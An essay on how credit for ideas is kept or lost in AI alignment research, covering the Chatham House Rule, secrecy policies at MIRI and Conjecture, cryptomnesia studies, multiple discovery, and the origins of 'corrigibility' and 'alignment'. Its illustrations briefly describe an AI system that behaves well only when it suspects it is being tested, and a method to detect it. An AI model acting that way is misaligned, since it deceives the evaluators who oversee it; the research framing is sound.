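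Workshop organisers have credited participants in very different ways. Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 people in November 2024 to discuss open-source AI and safety. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), recognise the participants as co-authors. This is generous, but it makes even participants who disliked the result its authors. For *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), which came from a workshop on computing education, participants could ask to be listed on the title page as contributors, but the organisers attributed no idea to any named person. This let people get credit for taking part without revealing what they had said.

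Thanking a reader also reveals that they saw the draft. An employee of one AI company might comment on an unpublished paper as a favour to a friend at another, and both employers would learn of it from the acknowledgements. Others in the field would also learn who had been invited to read the draft early and who hadn't.

### The Chatham House Rule

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, wrote the best-known rule for meetings where people want to speak freely, and any group can adopt it. The rule states: "When a meeting, or part thereof, is held under the Chatham House Rule ..."

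Suppose Alice, at an alignment workshop under the Rule, describes a way for an AI system to pass a safety test without being safe, and Bob turns this into a paper. The Rule allows Bob to publish the idea without asking Alice, but not to write that she or someone from her organisation suggested it. He may write that he heard it at a workshop, though an older wording from Chatham House would have ruled that out too. He would also comply with the Rule if he didn't mention where the idea came from, but readers would then assume it was his.

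The Rule therefore protects Alice from being quoted, but not from losing credit for the idea. If she later says publicly that it was hers, the people who heard her share it are best placed to confirm this, but the Rule, read literally, forbids them to.

Organisers often adopt the Chatham House Rule so that people who work for governments or corporations can take part when they otherwise couldn't. The technology lawyer Kendra Albert objects that, for everyone else, it can turn a useful contribution into unacknowledged and usually unpaid labour. Credit outside the room then depends on memory, which is likely to be worst for people whose contributions already get overlooked because of sexism and racism. Readers also can't take a speaker's interests into account. A claim that the public should trust companies more, for example, deserves different weight if a company lobbyist made it. Albert wants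 organisers to ask participants whether they would prefer payment, anonymity or credit.

Several AI safety events have used the Chatham House Rule. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation applied it to a closed workshop of just over 20 people in December 2024. Their public summary includes a suggestion that only vetted users should have access to models with certain kinds of hazardous knowledge. A participant presumably proposed this, and another may have objected, but a reader can't cite either of them. The AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024) applied the Rule to only some sessions, and the organisers promised to announce the terms on slides and aloud at the start of each one. More remarks can then be credited, provided the author remembers which session a remark came from. In *International AI safety dialogues*, the Institute for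 AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests a "Chatham House" rule because participants might then speak more freely.

People also use the name "Chatham House Rules" for different rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, announced "Chatham House Rules" for its first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. On its page about the *AI conference* (2015), the institute explained that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without their permission. It also published a list of the participants. This policy is stricter than the actual Rule about sharing ideas and looser about naming people. It suits an originator much better, because anyone who wanted to use the idea would have to talk to the originator first.

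FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, ran its London Alignment Workshop in March 2026 off the record by default, including conversations at the venue and messages on the event's platforms. Participants could lift the restriction by explicitly confirming that a conversation could be reported. The terms were written largely with journalists in mind, but they include an exception for consent, which the wording of the Chatham House Rule does not.

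The Rule is also hard to follow. Scott Garrabrant, the fifth author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", describes several accidental breaches in *On the Chatham House Rule*. Garrabrant once forwarded home a logistics email that showed who else was attending, not knowing that the Rule covered the list of participants. An unusual idea can also identify its originator even when nobody gives a name. After another event, Garrabrant mentioned that "someone" had given an interesting talk on a certain subject, and the listener, who had seen the same talk, knew at once who it was.

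Garrabrant wanted attendance to be secret only for people who asked, and suggested letting people waive the Rule at the end of an event. But he thought everything said should stay under it by default. Perhaps half the participants would choose anonymity for their remarks, and nobody could keep track of which half. This is a difficulty for Albert's proposal, although a written list of people who had waived the Rule, which an author could check when writing up, would probably solve most of it.

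### Ideas that stay inside an organisation

Participants in a workshop held under the Chatham House Rule may share the ideas they heard, but not who said them. Some alignment organisations have kept the ideas private too. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release was expected to have a specific safety benefit.

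MIRI's main worry was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more capable AI. It thought an insight like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, would be harmless to publish because it makes computation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and MIRI thought it would be very hard to predict which kind of insight its research would produce. It also reported that its researchers had been shying away from ideas they might not be able to share, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats. If so, some of the ideas that earned no public credit under the policy might not have existed without it.

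The policy disadvantages the people who have the ideas. Outsiders can't cite an internal result or use it to judge a job applicant. MIRI expected more trouble attracting donors and evaluating new researchers, and acknowledged that the longer it waited to publish, the more likely someone else was to find the same result. That person could then honestly claim to have published first, and would have no way of knowing that someone at MIRI had found it earlier.

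Crediting MIRI with many hidden discoveries would be a mistake, though. An employee discussing its 2025 fundraiser thought people might slightly overestimate how much the institute had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee also said this fear was not why MIRI had published no complete list of its outputs. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its main focus.

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, had a more detailed policy for containing information that could speed up progress towards AGI. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* let anyone hear about public projects, but restricted private projects to members of certain groups and secret projects to listed individuals. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, so a single colleague could block a researcher who wanted credit for an idea.

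If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%. Conjecture's policy was therefore to tell as few people as possible, which also left fewer witnesses to who thought of an idea. Each private or secret project had a document listing who knew about it, and for secret projects this had to be a precise list of people. That is a better record than most shared drafts leave, but it shows who knew an idea, not who had it first, and outsiders can't read it. Conjecture also told staff to share such information verbally where possible, and warned them that Google Docs keeps deleted text in its version history, which could have shown later who wrote what.

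In one of Conjecture's practice scenarios, an employee is at an informal alignment gathering when someone mentions a "super cool idea" related to the employee's secret project. The advice is to say nothing about the project, though the employee may find out how far the other person has got with the idea. The employee may have known the idea for a year and followed this policy exactly. But if both sides later publish, the outsider will remember explaining the idea to an attentive Conjecture employee who never mentioned having heard it before, and may well suspect theft.

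Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign confidentiality agreements repeating the policy, with dismissal for deliberate violations. Commercial secrets may also keep alignment work unpublished at companies that sell AI. The alignment researcher Daniel Tan (2026) thinks that laboratories probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is too closely tied to secrets about how they train their models. This is a guess that outsiders can't easily check. A friend at a laboratory who helps an outside author may have no right to accept thanks, because saying what the friend contributed could reveal what the laboratory knows.

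Some researchers keep secrets without a contract. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes keeping an idea private if the person who shared it thinks spreading it would be dangerous, even if the listener disagrees. The post makes an exception for ideas the listener reaches independently. But it acknowledges in a footnote that hearing the secret may steer the listener's research until they derive the idea again, and they may then wrongly believe they would have found it anyway.

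All these policies mainly restrict the spread of information. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a September 2022 proposal by an independent researcher writing as porby, describes a way to share it safely. In one of porby's hypothetical cases, a researcher with few contacts finds a technique that helps with alignment but would also make AI training much faster. The researcher should tell somebody, but telling the wrong person could be disastrous. In another, a researcher wants to know whether a project duplicates existing work but can't ask publicly without drawing attention to the project.

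porby's answer was a central hub where anyone could easily submit anything from a question to a whole paper, while permission to read would be hard to get. Contracts would bind the readers to secrecy. Permissions could also keep a company's work away from employees of its competitors, and some trusted readers would watch for submissions that ought to be connected and advise the people who had sent them. porby designed the hub for coordination rather than credit, but it would have given an unknown researcher what a well-connected one already has, namely a few respected people who know what the researcher thought of and when.

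porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. The general feeling was that the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them actually had. Nobody was enthusiastic about doing the coordinating, and porby doubted the wisdom of paying highly trusted researchers to do that instead of research. porby also expected that people in large organisations would submit only what they were willing to publish openly. Another participant objected that this was a collective problem, so asking individuals about their own needs was the wrong test, and that one shared space without layers of permission would certainly find users. porby still saw a gap but concluded that the proposal didn't fill it well. The people most able to run such a hub are also the people who need it least, since they already get sent the drafts.

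### Two private discussions made public

In September 2021, Yudkowsky held a series of private conversations about AI risk with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. MIRI later published them together with responses from other people. In one instalment of follow-ups, colours distinguish chat messages, text from a Google Doc and margin comments on the document. Nearly every contribution appears under a name, and most have a date and time. A background note that Bensinger added in November is labelled separately, so readers can tell it apart from the September exchange.

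Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, contributed one of these documents. At the top, he gave others permission to share his comments without asking, as long as they respected the limits on sharing the discussion he was commenting on. That discussion was between two other people, so he could release his own remarks but not what they revealed about it. He also wrote that the document was meant to show how the debate came across to one reader, and that he had probably misunderstood some of it. This caveat makes it harder to quote his first reactions later as settled opinions.

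Because MIRI kept the comments separate, a reader can trace even small ideas to particular people. Tallinn pictured advanced AI as approaching the edge of a pit, and suggested "the edge" and "the fall" as names for two stages. Yudkowsky proposed adding "a slide", for an AI that keeps becoming more capable in strange ways before it reaches the edge. Tallinn replied that the three terms together were much clearer. If they had written an ordinary essay together, it would have presented the terms as a set, and anyone citing them would have credited both men or the wrong one. But keeping the comments separate also makes the published discussion long and hard to follow. Tallinn thought the debate needed a lot of distilling before publication, but distilling removes this kind of detail.

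When Soares published his comments on a draft of OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond", he was free to share the comments, but Altman had written the draft. Soares made the cuts Altman asked for and marked the gaps, explaining that he didn't want to spread somebody's old private draft across the internet just because that person had shared it with him. In one comment, he partly agrees with a sentence that readers can't see. For another passage, he says only that the draft was phrased much like the published version.

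Soares corrected his typos, added links and labelled the blunter remarks he wrote afterwards, so readers can distinguish the comments Altman saw on the draft from what Soares wished he had said. OpenAI had already publicly thanked Soares for reviewing the draft, so he revealed nothing new about who had read it. A commenter whom the author hadn't named would have had a harder decision about whether to publish. Leaving out all the draft text doesn't keep the draft fully confidential, because an objection to a vague promise reveals that the draft contained one.

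### What an author can do

The first step is to ask the contributor whether the author may use the idea and, separately, whether the author may name them. Some contributors may agree only to the first, and others may want to be named only alongside a sentence saying that they disagree with the rest. Sending the exact wording lets the contributor correct it. The speaker's consent is arguably enough even for an idea heard under the Chatham House Rule, because the Rule exists largely to protect speakers, and "Alice suggested this in conversation" doesn't reveal that there was a workshop or who else was there. A literal reader could still object that consent doesn't lift the Rule's ban. The author can also agree on terms with contributors when a draft first goes out. Tallinn's note in effect made asking unnecessary.

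If the contributor refuses, or the author can't reach them, the author can write that "a workshop participant" suggested the point. This does nothing for the contributor's career, but it stops readers from crediting the author with the point, which is a large part of the purpose of honest acknowledgement. It also lets the contributor come forward later, although anyone else from the workshop could make the same claim. The author should keep the name in private notes in case the contributor's circumstances change. Adding detail is risky because "a government official at a workshop in Singapore" might describe only two or three people. Albert similarly says that giving a speaker's background is safe only if enough people in the room share it.

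Waiting makes sense when the obstacle is temporary, for example because the contributor is about to publish a write-up or leave an employer. The risk, as MIRI described, is that somebody else finds the idea in the meantime. If that person publishes first, the contributor may still be able to prove an earlier date. An agreed deadline is better than an open-ended promise to wait, since many drafts are never published.

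Leaving the idea out is right when the idea itself is confidential or dangerous, because no form of credit would make it acceptable to publish. This is hard to do fully, because an author who has heard in confidence that an experiment failed can delete every mention of it but can't go back to thinking it is worth running. The paper may then recommend a different approach for reasons that don't fully support it. Conjecture told its staff that, if asked directly, they should admit to following a policy that hid things and explain why. An author can similarly write that part of the reasoning came from a private source and can't appear in the paper.

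## How an idea loses its originator

An author can ask for permission to name someone, or keep the name in private notes, only while they still know whose idea it was. Often they don't know, even though nobody has stolen anything. The author may have forgotten hearing the idea (unconscious borrowing), or thought of it without help from the person who had it first (independent invention). The idea may have reached them through people who left out the name, or someone may have renamed it, so readers don't connect it with the older version.

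### Forgetting the source

Psychologists call unconscious borrowing cryptomnesia, and very simple tasks can produce it. In 1989 Alan Brown of Southern Methodist University and his student Dana Murphy had groups of four take turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals. According to The Wall Street Journal, each person named four items per category and then tried to write down the ones they had contributed. Brown and Murphy also asked for new items that nobody had mentioned. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that participants claimed other people's ideas in 3 to 9% of cases. An account quoted in The Marginalian (2014) adds that they made this mistake more often in writing than in speech.

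Brown and Murphy's method probably inflated the errors somewhat. Hollins, Lange and colleagues explain in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that participants had to recall as many items as they had originally produced. Someone who remembers three animals and must supply a fourth may knowingly write down somebody else's. Later experimenters let people leave blanks, and the errors persisted. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a computer to find words in a puzzle, and found substantially more borrowing than Brown and Murphy had. The rate depended on how long people waited before the test and how thoroughly they had processed the words.

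In the experiments most relevant to research, people improve each other's ideas. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four suggest unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas, only pictured other ideas, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, the students tried to list their own ideas, with instructions not to guess. On average, they claimed about 2% of other people's ideas they had done nothing with, 4% of those they had pictured and 11% of those they had improved. In a second experiment, students suggested ways to make their course, university, city and student life better. They claimed about 5% of other people's untouched ideas and 13% of the improved ones.

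Earlier experiments by the same group found even larger effects. Improving an idea once could triple the rate of borrowing, and improving it twice could raise the number of borrowed ideas to 13 times the usual level. A longer delay made the effect stronger. People still made the mistake when they were paid to avoid it, or when they were asked directly where each idea had come from. Telling them that a panel had judged an idea excellent didn't affect whether they remembered it as theirs.

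Perfect and Stark's explanation is that memories don't reliably record who had an idea. People infer the source from what they remember, and the effort of improving an idea feels much like the effort of thinking it up. Picturing an idea instead leaves memories of an image, which are easier to tell apart from memories of thinking up the idea. Gingerich and Sullivan's review of two decades of research, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), also found this kind of explanation the most plausible. Preston and Wegner showed that even irrelevant effort can mislead people. Pairs took turns solving anagrams, and participants claimed more of their partner's answers if they squeezed a handgrip during the problem and relaxed as the solution appeared. They made this mistake less often when they paid attention to where the feeling of effort came from.

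Most comments on a private draft try to improve someone else's ideas. An author who spends a month turning a reader's objection into a section has worked on it far more than the students in these experiments did, and may later remember the objection as their own. A reader who suggested three repairs to a proposal may likewise remember the whole proposal as their own.

People also credit others with their own ideas. When Hollins and colleagues asked people to recall their partner's ideas as well as their own, participants put their own ideas on the partner's list more often than they put the partner's on their own, so the errors aren't simply selfish. But they also describe an earlier experiment in which this pattern reversed for ideas that people had improved. That is worrying because researchers seldom publish an idea without improving it first.

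The experiments show that honest people claim other people's ideas as their own, and that working on an idea makes this more likely, but none of these percentages can be applied directly to alignment research. A student who has just heard dozens of uses for a brick has little reason to remember who suggested each one, whereas a researcher may vividly remember the conversation in which a colleague refuted their argument. Researchers also have emails and drafts to check. On the other hand, they usually wait longer than a week before publishing, and do much more work on the idea in the meantime.

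Real cases are hard to count because even the person involved may not know whether the idea came from someone else. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) describes how the statistician W. Allen Wallis co-wrote a textbook that numbered each table by its page. An economist wrote to say that Dunlap and Kurtz had done the same in a handbook from 1932. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office, where his predecessor had left it, and that he had noticed it but couldn't recall opening it. He thought he might have looked inside, seen the numbering, forgotten it, and then thought it up "fresh" years later, but he might equally have invented it alone.

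### Two people with the same idea

Independent invention is common enough that Merton thought it was the normal way for science to advance. He called such cases "multiples" and proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, somebody will solve a problem once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on it, so it is the discoveries only one person made that need special explanation.

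Merton and Elinor Barber closely studied 264 multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person). Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% led to strenuous fights over priority. The proportion fell to 72% in the eighteenth century and 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that scientists had become more aware that somebody else might be working on the same thing. But we can't use this collection to estimate what share of all discoveries are multiples, because it leaves out discoveries made by only one person.

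Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to find multiples automatically in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used a "disruption index", which is the number of later papers that cite a paper but not its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the number that cite the paper or its references. A high score suggests that the paper has replaced its predecessors. They selected 12,564 papers with high scores and at least 100 citations, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof, Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937.

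Li and colleagues found a few groups much larger than the rest, and the same pattern in three other collections, including Merton's. Such large groups would have been very rare if every discovery had attracted finders at the same average rate. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their method doesn't support so strong a claim. Two papers can replace the same predecessor even if the second author had read the first, and the sample contained only successful papers.

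Automatic searches for simultaneous discoveries can also pick up companion papers. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), researchers represented papers as points in an abstract space and looked for unusually close pairs. They examined 80 papers by hand and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of these were independent discoveries, in which the text mentioned the other team's work. The other 30 were companion papers by authors who had spread their findings over several publications.

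Duplication is much rarer among ordinary papers. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy uses the 1.2% figure to estimate a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

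More teams compete to make important discoveries. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 or 3% a year, probably nobody else will publish it within 20 years. If the chance is 10% a year, only 12% of such ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years. MIRI's worry that outsiders would find its unpublished results was therefore most reasonable for the results that looked most important.

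A small community reading the same drafts should produce many more duplicates than these averages suggest. Suppose thirty people read a draft that ends with an unsolved problem, and each has a 5% chance of noticing the same next step. The chance that at least two of them do is about 45%. If the thirty people had been working on thirty different problems, that chance would be close to zero. Readers of a draft have also just seen the same examples and failed solutions, so they are likely to try similar things next.

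Clancy describes some evidence from the First World War that shared reading makes scientists' research more alike. During the war, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists on opposite sides mostly stopped meeting. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides' research grew less alike each year until the war ended. By the same reasoning, the research of people who exchange unpublished work every week should grow more alike.

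Secrecy adds to the duplication because people outside the circle can't check whether someone has already had their idea. After the US patent office began publishing applications at 18 months instead of waiting for a decision, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15%. Presumably some inventors had been repeating work they had no way of finding. Similarly, an alignment researcher outside the main circles has no way of finding a draft that only twenty people have seen.

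When people in the same circle arrive at the same idea, they are only partly independent. Two readers who never discussed a draft may each deserve credit for the next step, but the author who set out the problem deserves some too. Apparent duplicates may also turn out to be different ideas. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the view that the supposed discoverers of energy conservation, a famous case of multiple discovery, had produced different pieces that others soon assembled into the theory. There is a similar question about the paperclip maximizer, the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. More than one person may have invented it, and they may not have had the same idea.

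### An idea in three conversations

An idea can also lose its originator's name even when everyone has a good memory. Suppose Nadia thinks of a way to catch an AI system that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. The tester gives the system the same task twice, once made to look like a test and once like ordinary work, and compares the results.

Over lunch, Nadia explains to Tom her idea of running each task twice. A month later, Tom is on a call with Lena, whose experiment isn't working, and he passes the idea on as something "a friend suggested". He doesn't name Nadia, because Lena has never met her and the name wouldn't help with the experiment. Lena tries the method and likes it. At a workshop that autumn, she tells Omar it's something "people have been talking about". Omar does a larger version of the experiment, writes it up, and thanks Lena for a helpful discussion.

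Tom left out Nadia's name in the second conversation, when he said "a friend". Lena never heard the name, so she couldn't pass it on. In the third conversation, the idea was no longer attributed to one particular person. An idea that "people" have been talking about sounds like common property, so Omar has less reason to ask where it came from. He can follow every rule about acknowledgements and still leave Nadia out. Readers will probably credit the idea to Omar, or to Lena if she is better known.

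Only Tom could have prevented this without any research, just by naming Nadia. If she had spoken at a meeting under the Chatham House Rule, he might not have been free to do so. Even careful people lose names over several steps. If Tom, Lena and Omar each had an 80% chance of passing on a name they knew, Nadia's would reach the write-up only about half the time.

Published ideas also pass through intermediaries, but readers can usually trace them. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, looked at physics papers that mention a discovery by its usual name without citing the papers that introduced it. In about 60% of these cases, the paper cited another work, often a review or a book, that did cite the original, so a reader can follow the references back in two steps. To get from Omar's write-up to Nadia, a reader would have to ask Lena and then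 Tom, and would depend on Lena remembering Tom's call and Tom remembering a lunch.

### Familiar ideas and new names

An idea can eventually become so familiar that nobody thinks it needs a source. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Physicists rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper when they mention general relativity, and their colleagues wouldn't suspect them of taking credit for it. Merton regarded this as the highest form of acknowledgement.

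Meng and colleagues measured how often this happens in physics. They used software to identify 343 topics, each with a distinctive phrase and at least one founding paper, and counted the papers that used the phrase without citing any founding paper. These "hidden citations" were about as common as ordinary ones (0.98 to 1). For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, they were 8.8 times as common, though the researchers treat their figures for individual papers as provisional because the method works on whole topics. Across topics, authors who mentioned a discovery became about 20% less likely to cite its founding paper after 20 years. How much people discussed the discovery mattered more than how often they had cited it, and the more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely each mention was to include a citation.

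Going uncredited does Einstein no harm, but it is much worse for someone whose idea has only circulated privately. Members of a small group may discuss an idea for a year, until they all treat it as background knowledge, before anyone outside has read about it. Whoever then writes it up may feel no more need to credit the originator than to credit Einstein, but outsiders will take the write-up as the source.

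People often know an idea by a term that someone other than its originator coined. Of the 880 papers that Meng and colleagues identified as founding a topic, 78.8% didn't contain the topic's later catchphrase in their title or abstract, so searching titles and abstracts for the phrase would miss most of them. Private drafts and conversations are even harder to find, because they may predate the term and search engines don't cover them.

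Researchers in different fields can also keep rediscovering the same idea and describing it in their own vocabulary. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the history of the branching process, a mathematical model of how a population grows or dies out when each member leaves a random number of descendants. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s. Galton and Watson rediscovered it in the 1870s, and several others did so between 1922 and 1944, including researchers working on telephone traffic, polymers and nuclear physics. Mathematicians now often call it the Galton–Watson process, which fits Stigler's law that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer.

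A new term can also start a quarrel. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca complained for more than 35 years that Vilfredo Pareto had taken his theory of the "political class" and made it famous as the theory of the "elite". Mosca accepted that other contemporaries had reached similar conclusions on their own, but he couldn't believe that Pareto had. He argued that plagiarism is hard to prove in the social sciences because anyone can repeat a concept in different words and add a little of their own. This also makes it hard for an innocent person to prove that they didn't take the concept. Merton repeatedly found accusations of relabelling, including in Freud's attack on Alfred Adler, but didn't judge who was right.

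Renaming an idea needn't hide where it came from, as Hubinger and colleagues' footnote about "optimization daemons" shows. A new term may also be clearer or mark a real change in the idea. Renaming becomes a problem when the person who coins the new term knows of an older one and doesn't mention it.

### Knowing appropriation

Knowing appropriation means presenting an idea as one's own while aware that it came from someone else. The published text may look the same as in an innocent case, so telling them apart requires checking what the writer had seen and when.

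| What happened | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious borrowing | The writer met the idea some time ago and then worked on it heavily | A message from shortly before publication in which the writer calls it someone else's idea |
| Independent invention | Dated notes from before any contact with the originator, with false starts | The same invented example or arbitrary detail as in the originator's draft |
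| Loss through intermediaries | Messages in which the idea reached the writer without a name | A message to the writer that names the originator |
| Restatement under a new term | A writer from another field who cites nobody using the older term | A working draft that contains the older term, later deleted |
| Knowing appropriation | A recent message naming the originator, or a credit removed before publication | The writer sent the originator the text beforehand, or corrected it promptly when told |

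A writer's access to the originator's draft shows little by itself about how they got the idea. Unconscious borrowing and deliberate theft both require access, and in a small community nearly everyone working on a problem will have had it. Proof that the writer had *no* access, even through other people, is much more useful because it leaves only independent invention. Shared incidental details can also suggest borrowing. Two people working separately on the same problem may well reach the same answer, but they are unlikely to illustrate it with the same imaginary robot. Shared mistakes are suspicious for the same reason, though Merton noted that scientists have sometimes made the same error independently.

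Matching words are a limited guide to where an idea came from. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises Bouville's argument that copying a few sentences that contain no original idea matters very little compared with stealing ideas. Someone can take a colleague's central argument and rewrite every sentence, while an honest author may reuse a stock phrase from a draft without noticing.

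Unconscious borrowing and knowing appropriation are the hardest cases to tell apart, because they can differ only in what the writer remembered. A sincere denial doesn't help, since a writer who has forgotten the source will sincerely deny borrowing the idea. Hollins and colleagues point out that both sides of a dispute could cite the experiments, the accuser to show that people do claim other people's ideas and the accused to show that they do so even when trying not to. Anger doesn't help either. Merton found that scientists of every rank, including many who had made their discoveries independently, reacted badly to the suggestion that someone else had made them first.

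The best evidence of whether a writer forgot where an idea came from is a record of what they knew close to publication. If Omar had emailed a colleague in March about "Nadia's trick" and published it as his own in April, he would be unlikely to have forgotten that it was hers. Forgetting would be quite likely if he had last encountered the idea in a conversation two years earlier and then spent months on his own experiments.

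Some writers have a feeling that they heard an idea somewhere and choose not to look through their messages. This falls between innocence and theft, because they don't know whose idea it was but could have found out, and they gain from not checking. Wallis handled the same uncertainty much better by telling the economist that he might have seen the earlier handbook.

An innocent omission can also become a knowing one after publication. Omar doesn't know Nadia exists when he publishes his experiment. Suppose Tom then reads it and tells him about the lunch. Omar can check with Nadia and add a sentence crediting her. If he believes Tom but leaves the text unchanged, he is knowingly keeping her name from readers.

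## Three origins traced: corrigibility, AI alignment and the paperclip maximizer

Nadia and Omar are invented, but alignment researchers have tried to find out who came up with several of the field's real terms. Three of these searches found dated records, and in each case the records contradicted someone's memory or lacked something that people wanted to know.

### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it doesn't resist when the people responsible for it try to correct it, change its goals or switch it off. In 2021 the researcher Koen Holtman posted a survey of what people in the field meant by "corrigibility". He wrote that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had coined the term, and that a 2015 paper from MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had introduced it to the field.

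Yudkowsky questioned this in the comments. He warned that his memory of his own life tends to be "worryingly fallible", but he remembered coining the term himself after brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop. Another reader was 94% confident that Miles had suggested it on Facebook, in a thread where Yudkowsky had asked for help naming the concept. The reader couldn't find the thread at first and pointed to a 2017 post in which Paul Christiano credited Miles. That was fairly weak evidence, since Christiano might only have been repeating what he had heard.

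The thread then turned up, and in it Miles had written in May 2014 that, after some thought, he would call it "Corrigible Reasoning". He defined corrigible as "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed" and added that AIs without this property would be "Incorrigible". Yudkowsky thanked the reader and agreed that Miles had invented the word.

The evidence that Miles suggested the name is very strong, because he wrote the comment himself, Facebook recorded its date, and the person with the competing claim withdrew it after reading the comment. Somebody might still have said "corrigible" at a workshop before May 2014, but Yudkowsky probably wouldn't have asked for a name on Facebook if he already had one he liked. Miles's comment uses the adjective rather than the noun "corrigibility", so a later brainstorming session may have produced the noun, and that may be what Yudkowsky remembered.

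Yudkowsky also wanted the post to distinguish the origin of the word from the origin of the idea. He suggested calling corrigibility "a name suggested by Robert Miles to denote concepts previously discussed at MIRI", and Holtman changed the text. The reader who had found the comment agreed that inventing a concept and naming it are different, and thought both were important.

The evidence for who originated the concept is weaker. Because the Facebook thread was a request for a name, it shows that the concept came before the word, but not who had the idea first. Christiano believed that Yudkowsky had introduced it, at least in the context of AI, while Yudkowsky suggested wording that credited discussions at MIRI, which could have involved several people. Nobody in the exchange produced a dated note from before the thread. Yudkowsky is probably the main originator, but the case for him depends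 much more on people's recollections than Miles's claim to the word does.

Four years earlier, Christiano's post had credited Yudkowsky with the concept and Miles with the name in a single sentence. Holtman said this post was his main source for crediting Miles, but he did not carry over the credit to Yudkowsky. Tom's remark about "a friend" is easier to excuse because he made it on a call, whereas Christiano's sentence was in print for anyone to copy.

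It may have been lucky that Yudkowsky objected at all. He said he usually doesn't insist on credit for concepts he invented, because it would look bad for the field if so many were traceable to him, but makes an exception for outright errors. So his silence about an attribution isn't good evidence that he agrees with it.

People also now use "corrigibility" for different things, which makes it harder to say what its originator should be credited with. In a 2019 paper, Holtman defined it by six mathematical properties, five of them taken from the 2015 paper, and proved that a particular design had them under stated conditions. Another researcher objected that an AI could be indifferent to its off switch in a formal model and still lack the property that mattered, a kind of thinking that defers to humans because it might be flawed. Holtman had assumed in 2019 that readers would think of the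 2015 list, but by the end of that year he had found that the informal meaning varied widely, and he later tried to avoid the word in technical papers. Credit for the five properties belongs to the 2015 paper, and credit for the broader idea to whoever was discussing it at MIRI before May 2014.

### AI alignment

"Alignment" is now the field's usual name, but MIRI previously called its goal "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger, who worked there, recalled that Stuart Russell suggested the new term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. MIRI preferred "alignment" to "value alignment" because it didn't want people to think the whole problem was value learning, in which an AI works out what humans value. Bensinger also found "value alignment" confusing, since it can suggest that people and AI systems each have values and the task is to bring the two sets together.

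Bensinger checked this against drafts of MIRI's research agenda. The drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Somewhat earlier, they had used phrases like "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

MIRI published the agenda as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". One participant in the discussion thought the original had disappeared from the internet, because MIRI had replaced it with a 2017 rewrite under another title. Bensinger supplied the original file and mentioned a page he had made listing MIRI's obsolete versions. Someone with only the rewrite could have dated MIRI's use of the term three years too late.

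Accounts of Russell's role conflict. Another participant asked him at an event they were co-hosting, and reported that Russell said he had not coined the name of the problem. This participant thought the idea went back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1960s. Someone also recalled Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named the "value alignment problem" and that the field's name came from that. Another recollection, given without a link, was that Yudkowsky had asked on Facebook for a good name for the field, as he had for corrigibility.

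Bensinger's memory and Russell's reported answer can both be right. Russell could have recommended to MIRI a term he had picked up from somebody else, or he could have been denying credit for one phrase while Bensinger was thinking of another. Russell's answer is second-hand, and its meaning depends on the exact question, which isn't known. One of them may also have misremembered. The memory experiments showed that people sometimes credit others with their own ideas.

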